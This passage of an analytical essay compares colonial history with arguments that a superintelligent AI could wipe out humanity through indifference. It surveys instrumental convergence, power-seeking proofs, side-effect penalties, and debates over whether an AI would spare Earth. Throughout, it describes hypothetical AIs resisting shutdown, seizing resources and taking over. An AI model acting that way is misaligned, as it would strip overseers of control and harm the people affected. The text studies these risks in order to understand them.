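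Hawaii is a better example of harm without conquest. A reader of Klaes's *Why Do We Fear Aliens?* (2010) remarked that the native population there fell by 90% in the century after contact, although contact was almost entirely peaceful. Estimates of the population when Captain James Cook arrived in 1778 range from little over 100,000 to nearly a million. A census a century later counted fewer than 50,000 native Hawaiians, so the 90% figure is right if the islands started with almost half a million people. "Almost entirely peaceful" is a slight overstatement, since Cook died in a fight there and Hawaiian chiefs later fought wars with imported guns. Still, foreigners did not conquer the islands in that century, and introduced diseases were the main cause of the decline.

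Cook had even tried to prevent some of this. He knew some of his men had venereal disease and ordered them to keep away from Hawaiian women. The order failed, and the disease spread. So visitors who foresee a harm and try to prevent it may still cause it.

How far Hawking's comparison applies to aliens depends partly on the disputed question of what killed most people in the Americas. Human diseases crossed the Atlantic easily because everybody involved was human, whereas alien germs might be unable to live in human bodies at all. The comparison is therefore more relevant if most of the deaths came from forced labour and the taking of land than if they came from disease, but the case would then be an example of greed rather than of a bug hitting a windshield.

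### Tasmania and the taking of land

Disease seems to have mattered less in Tasmania, where the British first settled in 1803. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island, and for twenty years the colony was small enough for the two groups to live alongside each other, though there were killings. Then in the 1820s settlers took over most of the open grassland, where Aboriginal people hunted, to graze sheep.

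Aboriginal Tasmanians fought back, spearing settlers and burning huts, and settlers attacked their camps, often at night. The historian Nicholas Clements estimates that the fighting killed over 200 colonists and perhaps 600 or more Aboriginal people. In 1828 the governor, George Arthur, declared martial law. Two years later, about 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers formed a line across the settled districts and marched south to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula. In several weeks they captured two people and killed two.

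Persuasion worked better. George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, travelled around the island and talked most of the survivors into leaving, partly with promises that the government did not keep. The authorities sent about 200 people to Flinders Island, off the north-east coast, where most of them died of disease in little over a decade. By 1847 only 47 were left in the settlement. Others survived elsewhere, including women who lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait, and many of today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend from them.

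Greed for pasture started the war, and fear made it worse. Settlers who had once ignored Aboriginal people or traded with them came to want them gone because they were dangerous. Some settlers clearly hated them too, but the hatred mostly followed the fighting. Unlike in the windshield comparison, a stronger side that starts out indifferent can become hostile when its victims resist, and people who have lost their food supply have little choice but to resist.

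The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that "settler colonialism destroys to replace", and that what happened in places like Tasmania follows from the purpose of settlement. Some colonisers mainly want people's labour, but settlers want land and intend to stay on it, so the people already there are in the way.

Wolfe's idea of elimination covers not only killing but also driving people off their land, taking their children to raise as settlers, and dissolving their communities by law. In 1887, for example, the United States Congress began to divide reservations into family plots and open the "surplus" to settlers. Native American holdings fell from about 138 million acres that year to about 48 million by 1934. Wolfe called invasion a structure rather than an event because such measures can continue long after the fighting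 stops.

Wolfe's strongest evidence comes from how the United States defined race. Slave owners profited from having more slaves, so the child of an enslaved mother was a slave, and later "one-drop" rules counted anyone with any known African ancestor as black. Native Americans had claims to land, and the rules for them often worked the other way. People with too much white ancestry could lose their status as Indians, and their claims with it. This difference makes more sense if the people making the rules wanted labour from one group and land from the other. Contempt for other races alone would probably have led to similar rules for both groups.

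Not every colony fits this pattern. Fur traders in Canada depended on Indigenous trappers for two centuries and had no wish to replace them, at least until farmers wanted the land. Wolfe's critics also say that a fixed "logic of elimination" makes Indigenous people look more passive than they were, since many bargained, fought or went to court, and some kept their land. But for a civilisation that wants another's territory and has no use for its labour, settler colonialism is a closer precedent than Columbus. As with the dam, the stronger side is taking a resource, but here it knows that people live there and sets about moving them.

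The law can also help people not to notice. Britain treated Australia as land without owners, although British officials could see that people lived there. Australia's High Court did not reject that idea until 1992, when it recognised the land rights of the Meriam people in the Torres Strait. This failure to recognise the owners was not innocent, because the settlers would have lost a continent by recognising them. An alien civilisation might find it just as convenient to decide that humans were not intelligent enough to count.

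### One species on one planet

All of these examples involve humans, so a sceptic can reasonably ask whether they apply to aliens. Klaes makes this objection to Hawking, arguing that our only solid evidence comes from life on one planet and that creatures elsewhere may not share the territorial habits of creatures here. They might have evolved on the moon of a giant planet, or somewhere scientists wouldn't expect to find life. Kilian takes a similar view of alien-invasion stories, which he thinks merely retell the history of Europe and North America with spaceships added.

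The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the reassuring evidence. Klaes then argues that living creatures are more cooperative than people used to think, that humanity has begun to look after its environment, and that the harshness of space would force people there to work together. These are also facts or guesses about life from one planet, so they are no better a guide to how aliens would behave than human cruelty is.

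An archaeologist who read Klaes's essay objected to the idea that evolution leads naturally towards benevolence, and expected aliens to be extremely varied, with "rapacious colonizers" in some places and "resource misers" in others. That variety is enough to support the second premise, and humans are already one example of an intelligent species that expands when it can.

The third premise depends even less on human nature, because living things without minds have done the same kind of harm. Cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, release oxygen as waste. About 2.4 billion years ago, the gas began to build up in the air. It poisoned many other microbes, and it may have frozen much of the planet by destroying the methane that had kept it warm. Nobody knows how many kinds of microbe died out, since microbes leave few fossils. The cyanobacteria did this damage by growing and giving off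 waste, without any history of empire or attitude towards other microbes.

This answers only half of the objection, because cyanobacteria are from Earth too. A growing population on Earth usually has to spread into places where something already lives, but one in space might not have to. Klaes points out that a spacefaring society could find vast resources in asteroids and comets, whereas the settlers of Tasmania had no empty grassland to use instead. That makes a fight over the Earth's surface unlikely, but such a society could still block the Earth's sunlight.

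## The same argument about advanced AI

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. The argument that one could destroy humanity without hostility is much like the argument about the bug and the windshield, except that people would have built the superintelligence on Earth, so it would not have to cross space to reach them. Philosophers and computer scientists have scrutinised the AI argument more closely, spending nearly two decades making it precise and looking for flaws.

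### Where the argument came from

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable AIs would share certain drives whatever their purpose. Even a robot built only to play chess, he argued, would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. Nobody would have to program these habits into it, because it can't win games if it is switched off. *Toy model*, a later online post, lists six such drives: to protect itself, acquire resources, improve itself, act rationally, keep its goals from changing and avoid fooling itself with counterfeit success.

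In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a line that people still repeat: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." Here the AI harms people by taking resources, without malice. The atoms are the weakest part of this argument, because all living human bodies together hold less chemical energy than the sunlight that falls on the Earth in a minute, and the land and light that people live on are worth far more.

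The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard terms in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a machine could be brilliant and care about nothing but paperclips. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means: survival, unchanged goals, better minds, better technology and more resources.

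Orthogonality is an answer to people who expect a very intelligent machine to be kind because it is intelligent. One of them, Waser, called ethics an "attractor" for intelligent behaviour, a state that intelligent agents tend to settle into. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) contrasts this with a bleaker speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine consuming the Earth to build computers as it tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers.

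In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could have two reasons to get rid of people: they might threaten it, and they are made of matter it could use. Killing people because they might interfere is strategic hostility, so only the second reason belongs to the windshield argument. Writers on AI often give both reasons together, so readers can easily miss that the second would still apply to an AI that people couldn't threaten.

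### The current version

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case for a wide readership in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AIs by training them and cannot choose exactly what the AIs end up wanting, so a superintelligence would probably pursue strange ends of its own. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that if such machines don't care about people and use the world's resources for themselves, "we tend to die as a side effect". The deaths would be a side effect if an AI's factories overheated the air, but if it covered farmland with solar panels, people would die because it had taken a resource they need.

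The book's website is more definite. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most likely outcome is that an AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. *Resources for Chapter 5*, also on the site, gives two main replies to people who hope for a better outcome: humans are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

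Since the book came out, they and their colleagues have written more about prevention than about the argument. MIRI published a draft international agreement against building superintelligence in November 2025. In May 2026, it still judged catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with current methods (MIRI, 2026).

The case fits the four premises with few changes.

| Premise | In the argument about AI | Main support |
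|---|---|---|
| A wide gap in capability | AI does not stop improving at the human level | How fast programs have overtaken people at particular tasks |
| Expansion | A superintelligence gathers more and more resources | Instrumental convergence |
| Harm by default | Its industry takes or spoils what people live on | People's need for land, light and a mild climate |
| No sufficient reason to take care | Its final goals give people too little weight | Orthogonality, and the difficulty of choosing an AI's goals |

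*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, is a shorter statement of the case. Its example for the gap in ability is the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

Orthogonality alone is not enough to support the fourth premise, because it establishes only that an uncaring superintelligence is possible. The argument also depends on the builders failing to make a caring one, and reviewers have challenged this claim most strongly. Lawfare, a site on law and security, considers the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

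### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to prove the claim about resources in a simple model. The world consists of n regions. At every step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it puts in a region determine which actions it can take there. Each action changes the region's state and may use up resources or produce new ones. "Resources" include matter, energy, technology, or whatever an agent needs to reach a region it hasn't yet visited.

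When the agent stops, it scores the final state s of the world by adding up its scores for the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent chooses the feasible plan with the highest total score. If a region gets the same score whatever happens there, it can matter to the agent only as a source of supplies for work elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it has no permanent cost and at some point yields something new. Solar panels are their example, since the panels take energy to make but pay it back. Suppose that a region contains a cheap lunch, and that the agent can begin it with resources it isn't using. Three results follow:

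1. If the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one of its best plans takes resources from there. Another plan that leaves the region alone may be equally good.
2. If those resources also let the indifferent agent score higher elsewhere than it ever could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
3. If the agent does care about the region, every best plan still takes resources from it, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could add to or subtract from its score.

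These results are weaker than they sound, because an action counts as taking resources if it gets anything new out of the region. Putting up one harmless solar panel in a desert would qualify. To show that an agent might take everything, Benson-Tilsen and Soares add a toy example called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

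Suppose the agent cares only about region A, which starts as 000, and is indifferent to region H, which starts as 101. Using A alone, it can burn one bit to flip another and finish with a single 1. If it burns H's three bits instead, it can flip all of A and finish with three 1s. In general, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns all or all but one of the bits in H.

Caring about H does not make the agent leave it alone. If it wants 1s there too, it flips some of H's bits and burns others, leaving at most one 0. Inhabitants who like 0s lose either way, much as wild flowers do when a gardener who loves a meadow plants it with roses.

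### What it takes to save a region

A single region makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that region B holds r units of resources and costs e units to exploit, that the agent already has R units from elsewhere, and that each unit is worth one point to it. It gets R + r − e points if it exploits B and R if it leaves B alone. An agent that gives B no weight therefore takes it whenever r is greater than e. If the agent also puts a weight w on leaving B intact, B survives only if

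w > r − e

The agent gives up r − e by leaving B alone. With r = 100 and e = 30, that difference is 70, so a weight of 69 is too little for the agent to spare B and a weight of 71 is enough.

Each of the four premises corresponds to part of this calculation. A wide gap in capability keeps e low, because inhabitants who can fight back raise it. Expansion brings B within reach. Harm by default requires r to be greater than e, and the lack of a sufficient reason to take care means that w is less than r − e.

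The amount available elsewhere, R, makes no difference because it is on both sides. Tipler, who had once argued that self-copying probes would fill the galaxy, thought that powerful machines would leave people alone because resources are abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere is not enough, because exploiting B must also use more resources than it yields. They doubt that this is true of the Earth. By Freitas's estimates, a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it hold about 100 million joules, or ten days' worth of sunlight.

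That reply works only if the agent values its last unit of resources about as much as its first. If it values extra resources less as R grows, a small w might save B once the agent is rich. An agent that only wants one quart of milk has no use for B.

The model also assumes that the agent can work out the best possible plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that no real system could, but expect a powerful one to strip a region if it could find a way. The model also assumes that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, so it covers the taking of resources but not side effects, such as smoke from a factory in one region poisoning the next.

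### The robot and the vase

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues gave the standard example of an AI side effect in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). A robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase of water in its way. If its reward depends only on the box, it may knock the vase over because the quickest route goes through the vase. The robot gains nothing from breaking the vase and would do just as well if the vase weren't there, so this example matches the windshield much more closely than Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms does.

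Suppose the robot loses c points by walking round the vase. A robot that gives the vase no weight will break it however small c is, but one that gives it a weight greater than c will walk round it. Since c is usually tiny, a little concern would prevent most such accidents, whereas r − e may be very large if the victim lives on something valuable. But nobody can list in advance everything a robot should avoid breaking.

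Researchers have therefore tried to make AIs avoid unnecessary changes in general. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

reward for the task − β × (change compared with a baseline)

where β sets how much change matters. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed measuring change by how many states of the world the agent could once have reached but no longer can. By this measure, breaking a vase is serious because the robot can't unbreak it, while moving a chair hardly counts.

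Choosing the baseline is hard. If the agent compares the world with how it started, it has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna's test cases, the agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it. If the agent compares the world with what would have happed had it done nothing, it may undo its own good work. For example, after earning a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, it may put the vase back on, since the vase would have broken without it. One remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment.

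Alexander Turner and colleagues penalised any change, up or down, in how well the agent could achieve various other goals. In a 2020 test in SafeLife, a simulated world of living patterns, the penalty reduced side effects even with only one other goal, generated at random. Penalising increases in ability also discourages an agent from gathering resources, so the method is relevant to both kinds of harm. But it works only if β is set correctly. The penalty acts like w, so it changes nothing if it is too small and keeps the agent from doing its job if it is too large.

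On the scale of a planet, the unintended side effects of industry may be the greater danger. A reply to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* calls damage to the climate from rapid industrialisation more important and more plausible than a sphere of collectors around the Sun. Some arithmetic supports this. Humanity's energy use releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Ten doublings would bring that to about 40 watts, nearly as much as a shell of collectors at Jupiter's distance would add. An industry powered by nuclear fusion, for example, would reach that level in a decade if it started at humanity's present energy use and doubled every year.

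### From useful to likely

Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow denies that this follows, because an agent's behaviour depends on how hard a thing is to get as well as how useful it would be. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve a great deal, but Gallow isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

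Gallow then tests the conclusion directly by supposing that nobody knows what a superintelligent agent called Sia wants. Gallow gives each possible outcome a random value, with the same average for each, and learning one value gives no clue to the others. Under these assumptions, when Sia chooses between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one makes her rich or keeps her alive.

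Some differences do appear in more complicated choices, and Gallow finds three:

- *Less left to chance.* If the random values follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts whose results are more certain. The range of values that an act might have for her is proportional to √(Σp²), where the p's are the probabilities of its possible results. This is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely results. An act with a wider range is more often the best of several, and more often the worst.
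- *More choices later.* Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits four times out of five.
- *Unchanged desires.* In many simple cases, Sia does better by keeping her present desires, because a future self with different ones might choose something she doesn't want now.

None of these is a general tendency to acquire resources or survive. If each round of Russian roulette led to another choice, the preference for more choices could even make Sia more likely to play. Gallow adds that a more likely choice may still be very unlikely. For example, people picking a number up to a billion prefer round numbers, but hardly any will pick exactly 500 million.

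Defenders can object to how Gallow picks desires at random. If every possible world gets its own random value, an agent that loves a world with 1,000 paperclips is no more likely than any other agent to love one with 1,001. Agents with most real goals would value such similar worlds similarly. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, from an online encyclopedia of such arguments, limits the claim to most goals with a short description, such as making paperclips or diamonds. More resources probably help with most of these goals.

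This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on which goals an AI would have. Gallow raises the same issue, noting that if people train Sia for a task, she is more likely to want to do that task than something picked at random. Gallow recommends studying what future systems are likely to want, since armchair reasoning can't settle it.

Other critics object to different parts of the inference from what would be useful to an AI to what it is likely to do. Nate Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the main existing accounts don't support Bostrom's frightening conclusion.

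Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), reject the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent is irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. But an agent that drops a goal at noon may have taken those means until then, and after noon it no longer has the goal. One reply is that people will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present values, as humans mostly do. The dispute matters less for the windshield argument than for attempts to correct an AI, since a machine could strip a region of resources long before its goals changed.

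### When power is tempting

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the claim that agents seek power. Tarsney objects that earlier proofs assume too much about the agent's surroundings, such as the separate regions in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. His model allows any finite sequence of choices and chance events, and an agent in it has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the final outcome.

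If one position allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first position. If that position gives the agent more influence in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even accept some risk to get it. Survival usually counts as power in this sense, because a living agent can act, or can do nothing and get the same result as if it were dead.

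Gallow found no such preference in a choice between two acts. The results differ partly because Tarsney's agents care only about how things end, while Gallow's Sia may also care about how she gets there. Tarsney accepts that an agent that strongly dislikes seeking power might not seek it, but points out that someone who knew nothing about the agent's goals would have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it.

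Many real choices can't be ranked by how much useful power they offer unless we know something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/3. In another, it can raise the chance of any one of them to 1/2, which leaves each of the others at 1/6. If the agent hates one outcome and is happy with the rest, its chance of a good result is 100% in the first position and 83% in the second. If it is happy with only one outcome, the figures are 33% and 50%.

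This problem shrinks as an agent comes closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for such an agent, whatever it wants. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than for agents with rivals who can stop them. A wide gap in capability therefore makes the weaker side helpless and also makes the stronger side's behaviour easier to predict.

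Power over outcomes need not come at anyone else's expense, though. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. But if people and an AI wanted the same land for different purposes, they could hardly all get their way.

### How much power, and at what price

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful and that many agents might seek some of it. But the argument for catastrophe requires that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this much stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. By analogy, Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter.

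For the same reason, the argument needs an AI that gives people far too little weight, or gives something else so much weight that it outweighs them. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would have slightly wrong goals but be harmless. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run medical trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older language model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Soares's general reply to such evidence is that we should expect a weak system to behave well whether it cares about people or about something that only overlaps with their welfare for now.

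Thorstad's more technical objections concern a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, which counts the ways of distributing rewards among possible states. In a simplified version, an agent could end up in one of four states, including shutdown, each with a different reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible distributions, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. With 100 of these states and the same three alternatives, the highest reward is in Dreamland in about 97% of the distributions.

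If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, this would be an easy way to make AIs safe. But if a clever agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being shut down, the number of states is a poor predictor of what it will do. Thorstad also doubts that such counts show how easily an agent could have turned out badly. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that does not mean a decent person was lucky not to become a mugger.

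Dreamland is a strong objection to counting states, but it mostly doesn't apply to the regional model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with an agent that has a particular goal, rather than counting goals, and work out when it would take resources from a region it doesn't care about. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank even fits their third result, as a case where w is greater than r − e. The remaining disagreement is about w. Thorstad expects a superintelligence to learn enough about morality to give people substantial weight, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to understand morality perfectly well and not care.

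## Whether an indifferent power would spare the weaker party

The fourth premise is that the stronger side lacks a sufficient reason to take care. How strong a reason it needs depends on what it gives up by leaving the weaker side alive and able to go on living. An alien civilisation would give up about as much by sparing the Earth as a superintelligence would.

### The price of sparing the Earth

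By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance, d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR², so its share of the light is

πR²/4πd² = (R/2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6,370 kilometres and orbits 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Builders who collected all the rest would lose as much energy in a year as the Sun emits in a seventieth of a second.

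This is a minimum because the Sun is much wider than the Earth. Collectors halfway between the two would have to leave a gap about 55 times as wide as the Earth to avoid blocking some of its sunlight. About 5 parts in a million of the Sun's light would go through such a gap, though collectors further out could catch nearly all the light that missed the Earth. Sparing the Earth would take few of the builders' resources, but they would have to leave the gap deliberately and keep it in line with the Earth all year.

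Sparing the Earth's matter would mean giving up a larger share of the available resources than sparing its sunlight. The Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets and about 0.2% of the mass of all the planets, which is roughly five million times its share of the Sun's light. Builders who could mine the Sun would need the Earth much less, because the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years (*On Eating the Sun*, 2025) and the Earth's mass is only three millionths of the Sun's. But if they dismantled the Sun, the Earth would lose its light. They could replace it with an artificial sun, which would need to burn only about 300 kilograms of hydrogen a second if it wasted nothing. People would then depend on somebody to keep it running, and an indifferent power would have no reason to do that.

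For an AI, the biggest drawback of sparing people may be delay. Building factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate people live in, so the AI would have to build more slowly or move its industry off the planet first. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

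Delay matters to anyone who wants distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying some of them out of reach. A craft that left now at almost the speed of light could eventually get about 16 billion light years away, measured by today's distances, and this limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses about 1 in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies, and a month's delay about 1 in 60 billion. That fraction is tiny, but to somebody who expects to own billions of galaxies it is worth far more than the sunlight that falls on one planet. Aliens who reached the Sun after many other stars would lose less, because their work elsewhere could continue while they took care here.

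Saving the people without the planet would take even fewer resources. At 100 watts each, all human bodies together use about 800 billion watts, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Greenblatt expects that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, and that keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might take a trillionth. So an AI that cared very slightly about people might boil the oceans and keep everybody in shelters, where they would survive as a displaced civilisation.

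### Soares, Christiano and Yudkowsky

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023 to answer people who thought that an indifferent AI would mine asteroids and ignore the Earth. He replied that the AI could use all of the asteroids, the Earth and the Sun. He added a motive closer to strategic hostility: people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and getting rid of them might be easier than watching them for ever.

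The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered in the comments that Soares should put numbers on the argument. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. With so little to gain, even a faint preference for people to live, or to die, would matter more than the resources. He calculated that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and said that people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

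Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he thought the most likely cause was AIs fighting one another, since a lead of a few days could decide a war even if it made no difference to anyone's long-run wealth. He considered death through pure indifference possible but less likely. Carl Shulman, who largely agreed with him, also doubted that an AI would need to kill people to stop them from building a rival. He wrote that several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

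Soares replied that he had only set out to explain what a truly indifferent AI would do. He considered whether an AI would be indifferent a separate question, and he thought that making one care even a tiny bit was almost as hard as giving it the right values.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024), compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to a sum of money. Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77. Arnault would never notice losing $77, but that alone won't make him give it to a stranger.

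Readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. But he chose causes he cared about, which is Yudkowsky's point. If he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more possible gifts than that.

Another reader pointed out that people would only be asking to keep sunlight they already had, and that Arnault would surely grant such a modest request. He probably would, since most people think it worse to take something than to withhold a gift. But an indifferent AI would lose the same amount of energy whether it gave people sunlight or let them keep it.

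A third reader imagined people pleading with GPT-100, a much later AI. It asks why it should give humans an Earth when GPT-99, GPT-98 and all its other predecessors would want one too. This is a good objection to assuming that the stronger party would give up only one planet by sparing the weaker. An AI or alien civilisation that spared the weak on principle would have to give up resources for everyone the principle covered.

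Soares and Christiano agree that a power that gives people's survival no weight at all would not spare them if doing so took any resources. In a larger universe, sparing them would take a smaller share of the total, but never zero. They disagree about whether the stronger side would give people's survival exactly zero weight and, if it gave it some, whether its other preferences would get in the way of sparing them.

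### Whether a little concern would be enough

Christiano's case for slight concern begins with humans, who are the only example available. He thinks people would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the interests of weaker creatures. He also expects minds to have many loosely connected preferences, and each of them is another chance for some kindness to get in. If there are k independent preferences, each with a chance p of favouring people's survival, the chance that at least one does is

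1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a thousand preferences with one chance in a thousand each, this comes to 63%.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that preferences work so independently of one another in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who want to conserve nature might still get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably also want to change it. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or decide that all living things count almost equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. It might also grant people's wishes, including somebody's wish for everyone to die.

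Christiano finds this implausible, since someone who tried to help a weaker species and found that it hated the help would normally try something else. Soares partly conceded in that discussion, and came to think it more likely that a badly made AI would keep people and alter them instead of killing them. Most of the outcomes he and Yudkowsky describe leave somebody alive, so they are better evidence that people would lose control of their future than that everyone would die.

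Caring a little about the weaker party may also not be enough to save it. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI willing to pay one dollar for a person's survival. While the Earth is intact, air and food are freely available, but once the AI has begun to dismantle the planet, they become expensive products that a dollar no longer covers.

Greenblatt lists three further reasons why an AI's slight concern for humans might not save them. An AI might be so impatient that it saw a month's delay as a major loss. Several AIs might be racing one another, so that any that slowed down would lose a large share of what they were competing for. Or an AI might never get round to sparing humans, just as large companies seldom manage to pursue tiny, cheap aims unrelated to their business.

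He guesses that an AI that had taken over would care at least slightly about people 85% of the time, but that this concern would be too weak to save them about 20% of the time. On these guesses, people would survive its industrial activity in roughly 70% of cases. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively wanted people dead, he estimates about a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die.

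Nobody has data to support these numbers, and the others depend heavily on the 85% chance of even slight concern. A reader of Greenblatt's notes put that chance at no more than 10–15%, in which case slight concern would save people only about 10% of the time.

Competition might also remove any initial concern for people, because AIs that used no resources on them would grow faster. A patient AI could put off being kind until it had won, but that would be too late for anyone who had died in the meantime.

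### Trade

People could try to make themselves useful to a stronger side that doesn't care about them. The usual objection is that humans don't trade with ants, but Grace (2023) thinks ants could do plenty of things worth trading for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks behind walls or carrying glue into cracks.

Grace estimates what it would cost to pay ants to clean. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, so $5 a day might be enough to attract them. A colony can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, which is probably more than the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor weigh. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

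People don't hire ants because they can't explain the job or promise to pay. Both sides would benefit if the ants agreed to leave the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, but people can't propose it to them. An AI could talk to people, so it would not face this obstacle. Neither would aliens, provided that they recognised humans as somebody to talk to.

But Grace admits that the comparison is also less encouraging in one way, because ants can do things humans can't, whereas an AI might eventually do everything people can. It could still pay people to get out of its way, but only if moving them by force cost more.

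Optimists sometimes appeal to comparative advantage, which lets even a party that is worse at everything gain from trade. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both countries still get what they wanted, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

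The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the possibility that Freedonia could get rid of the Sylvanians. Freedonia gains one hour from the trade, so it would do better to seize Sylvania's land if that saved two. Comparative advantage shows only that both sides do better by trading than by ignoring each other.

A rough calculation shows when land could yield more work by powering machines than by feeding people. Crops turn at most about 1% of the sunlight on a field into food, so it takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight to feed a human body that runs on 100 watts. Solar panels on the same land, at 20% efficiency, would produce 2,000 watts of electricity. Once a machine can do a person's work on less than 2,000 watts, whoever controls the land gets more out of it without the person.

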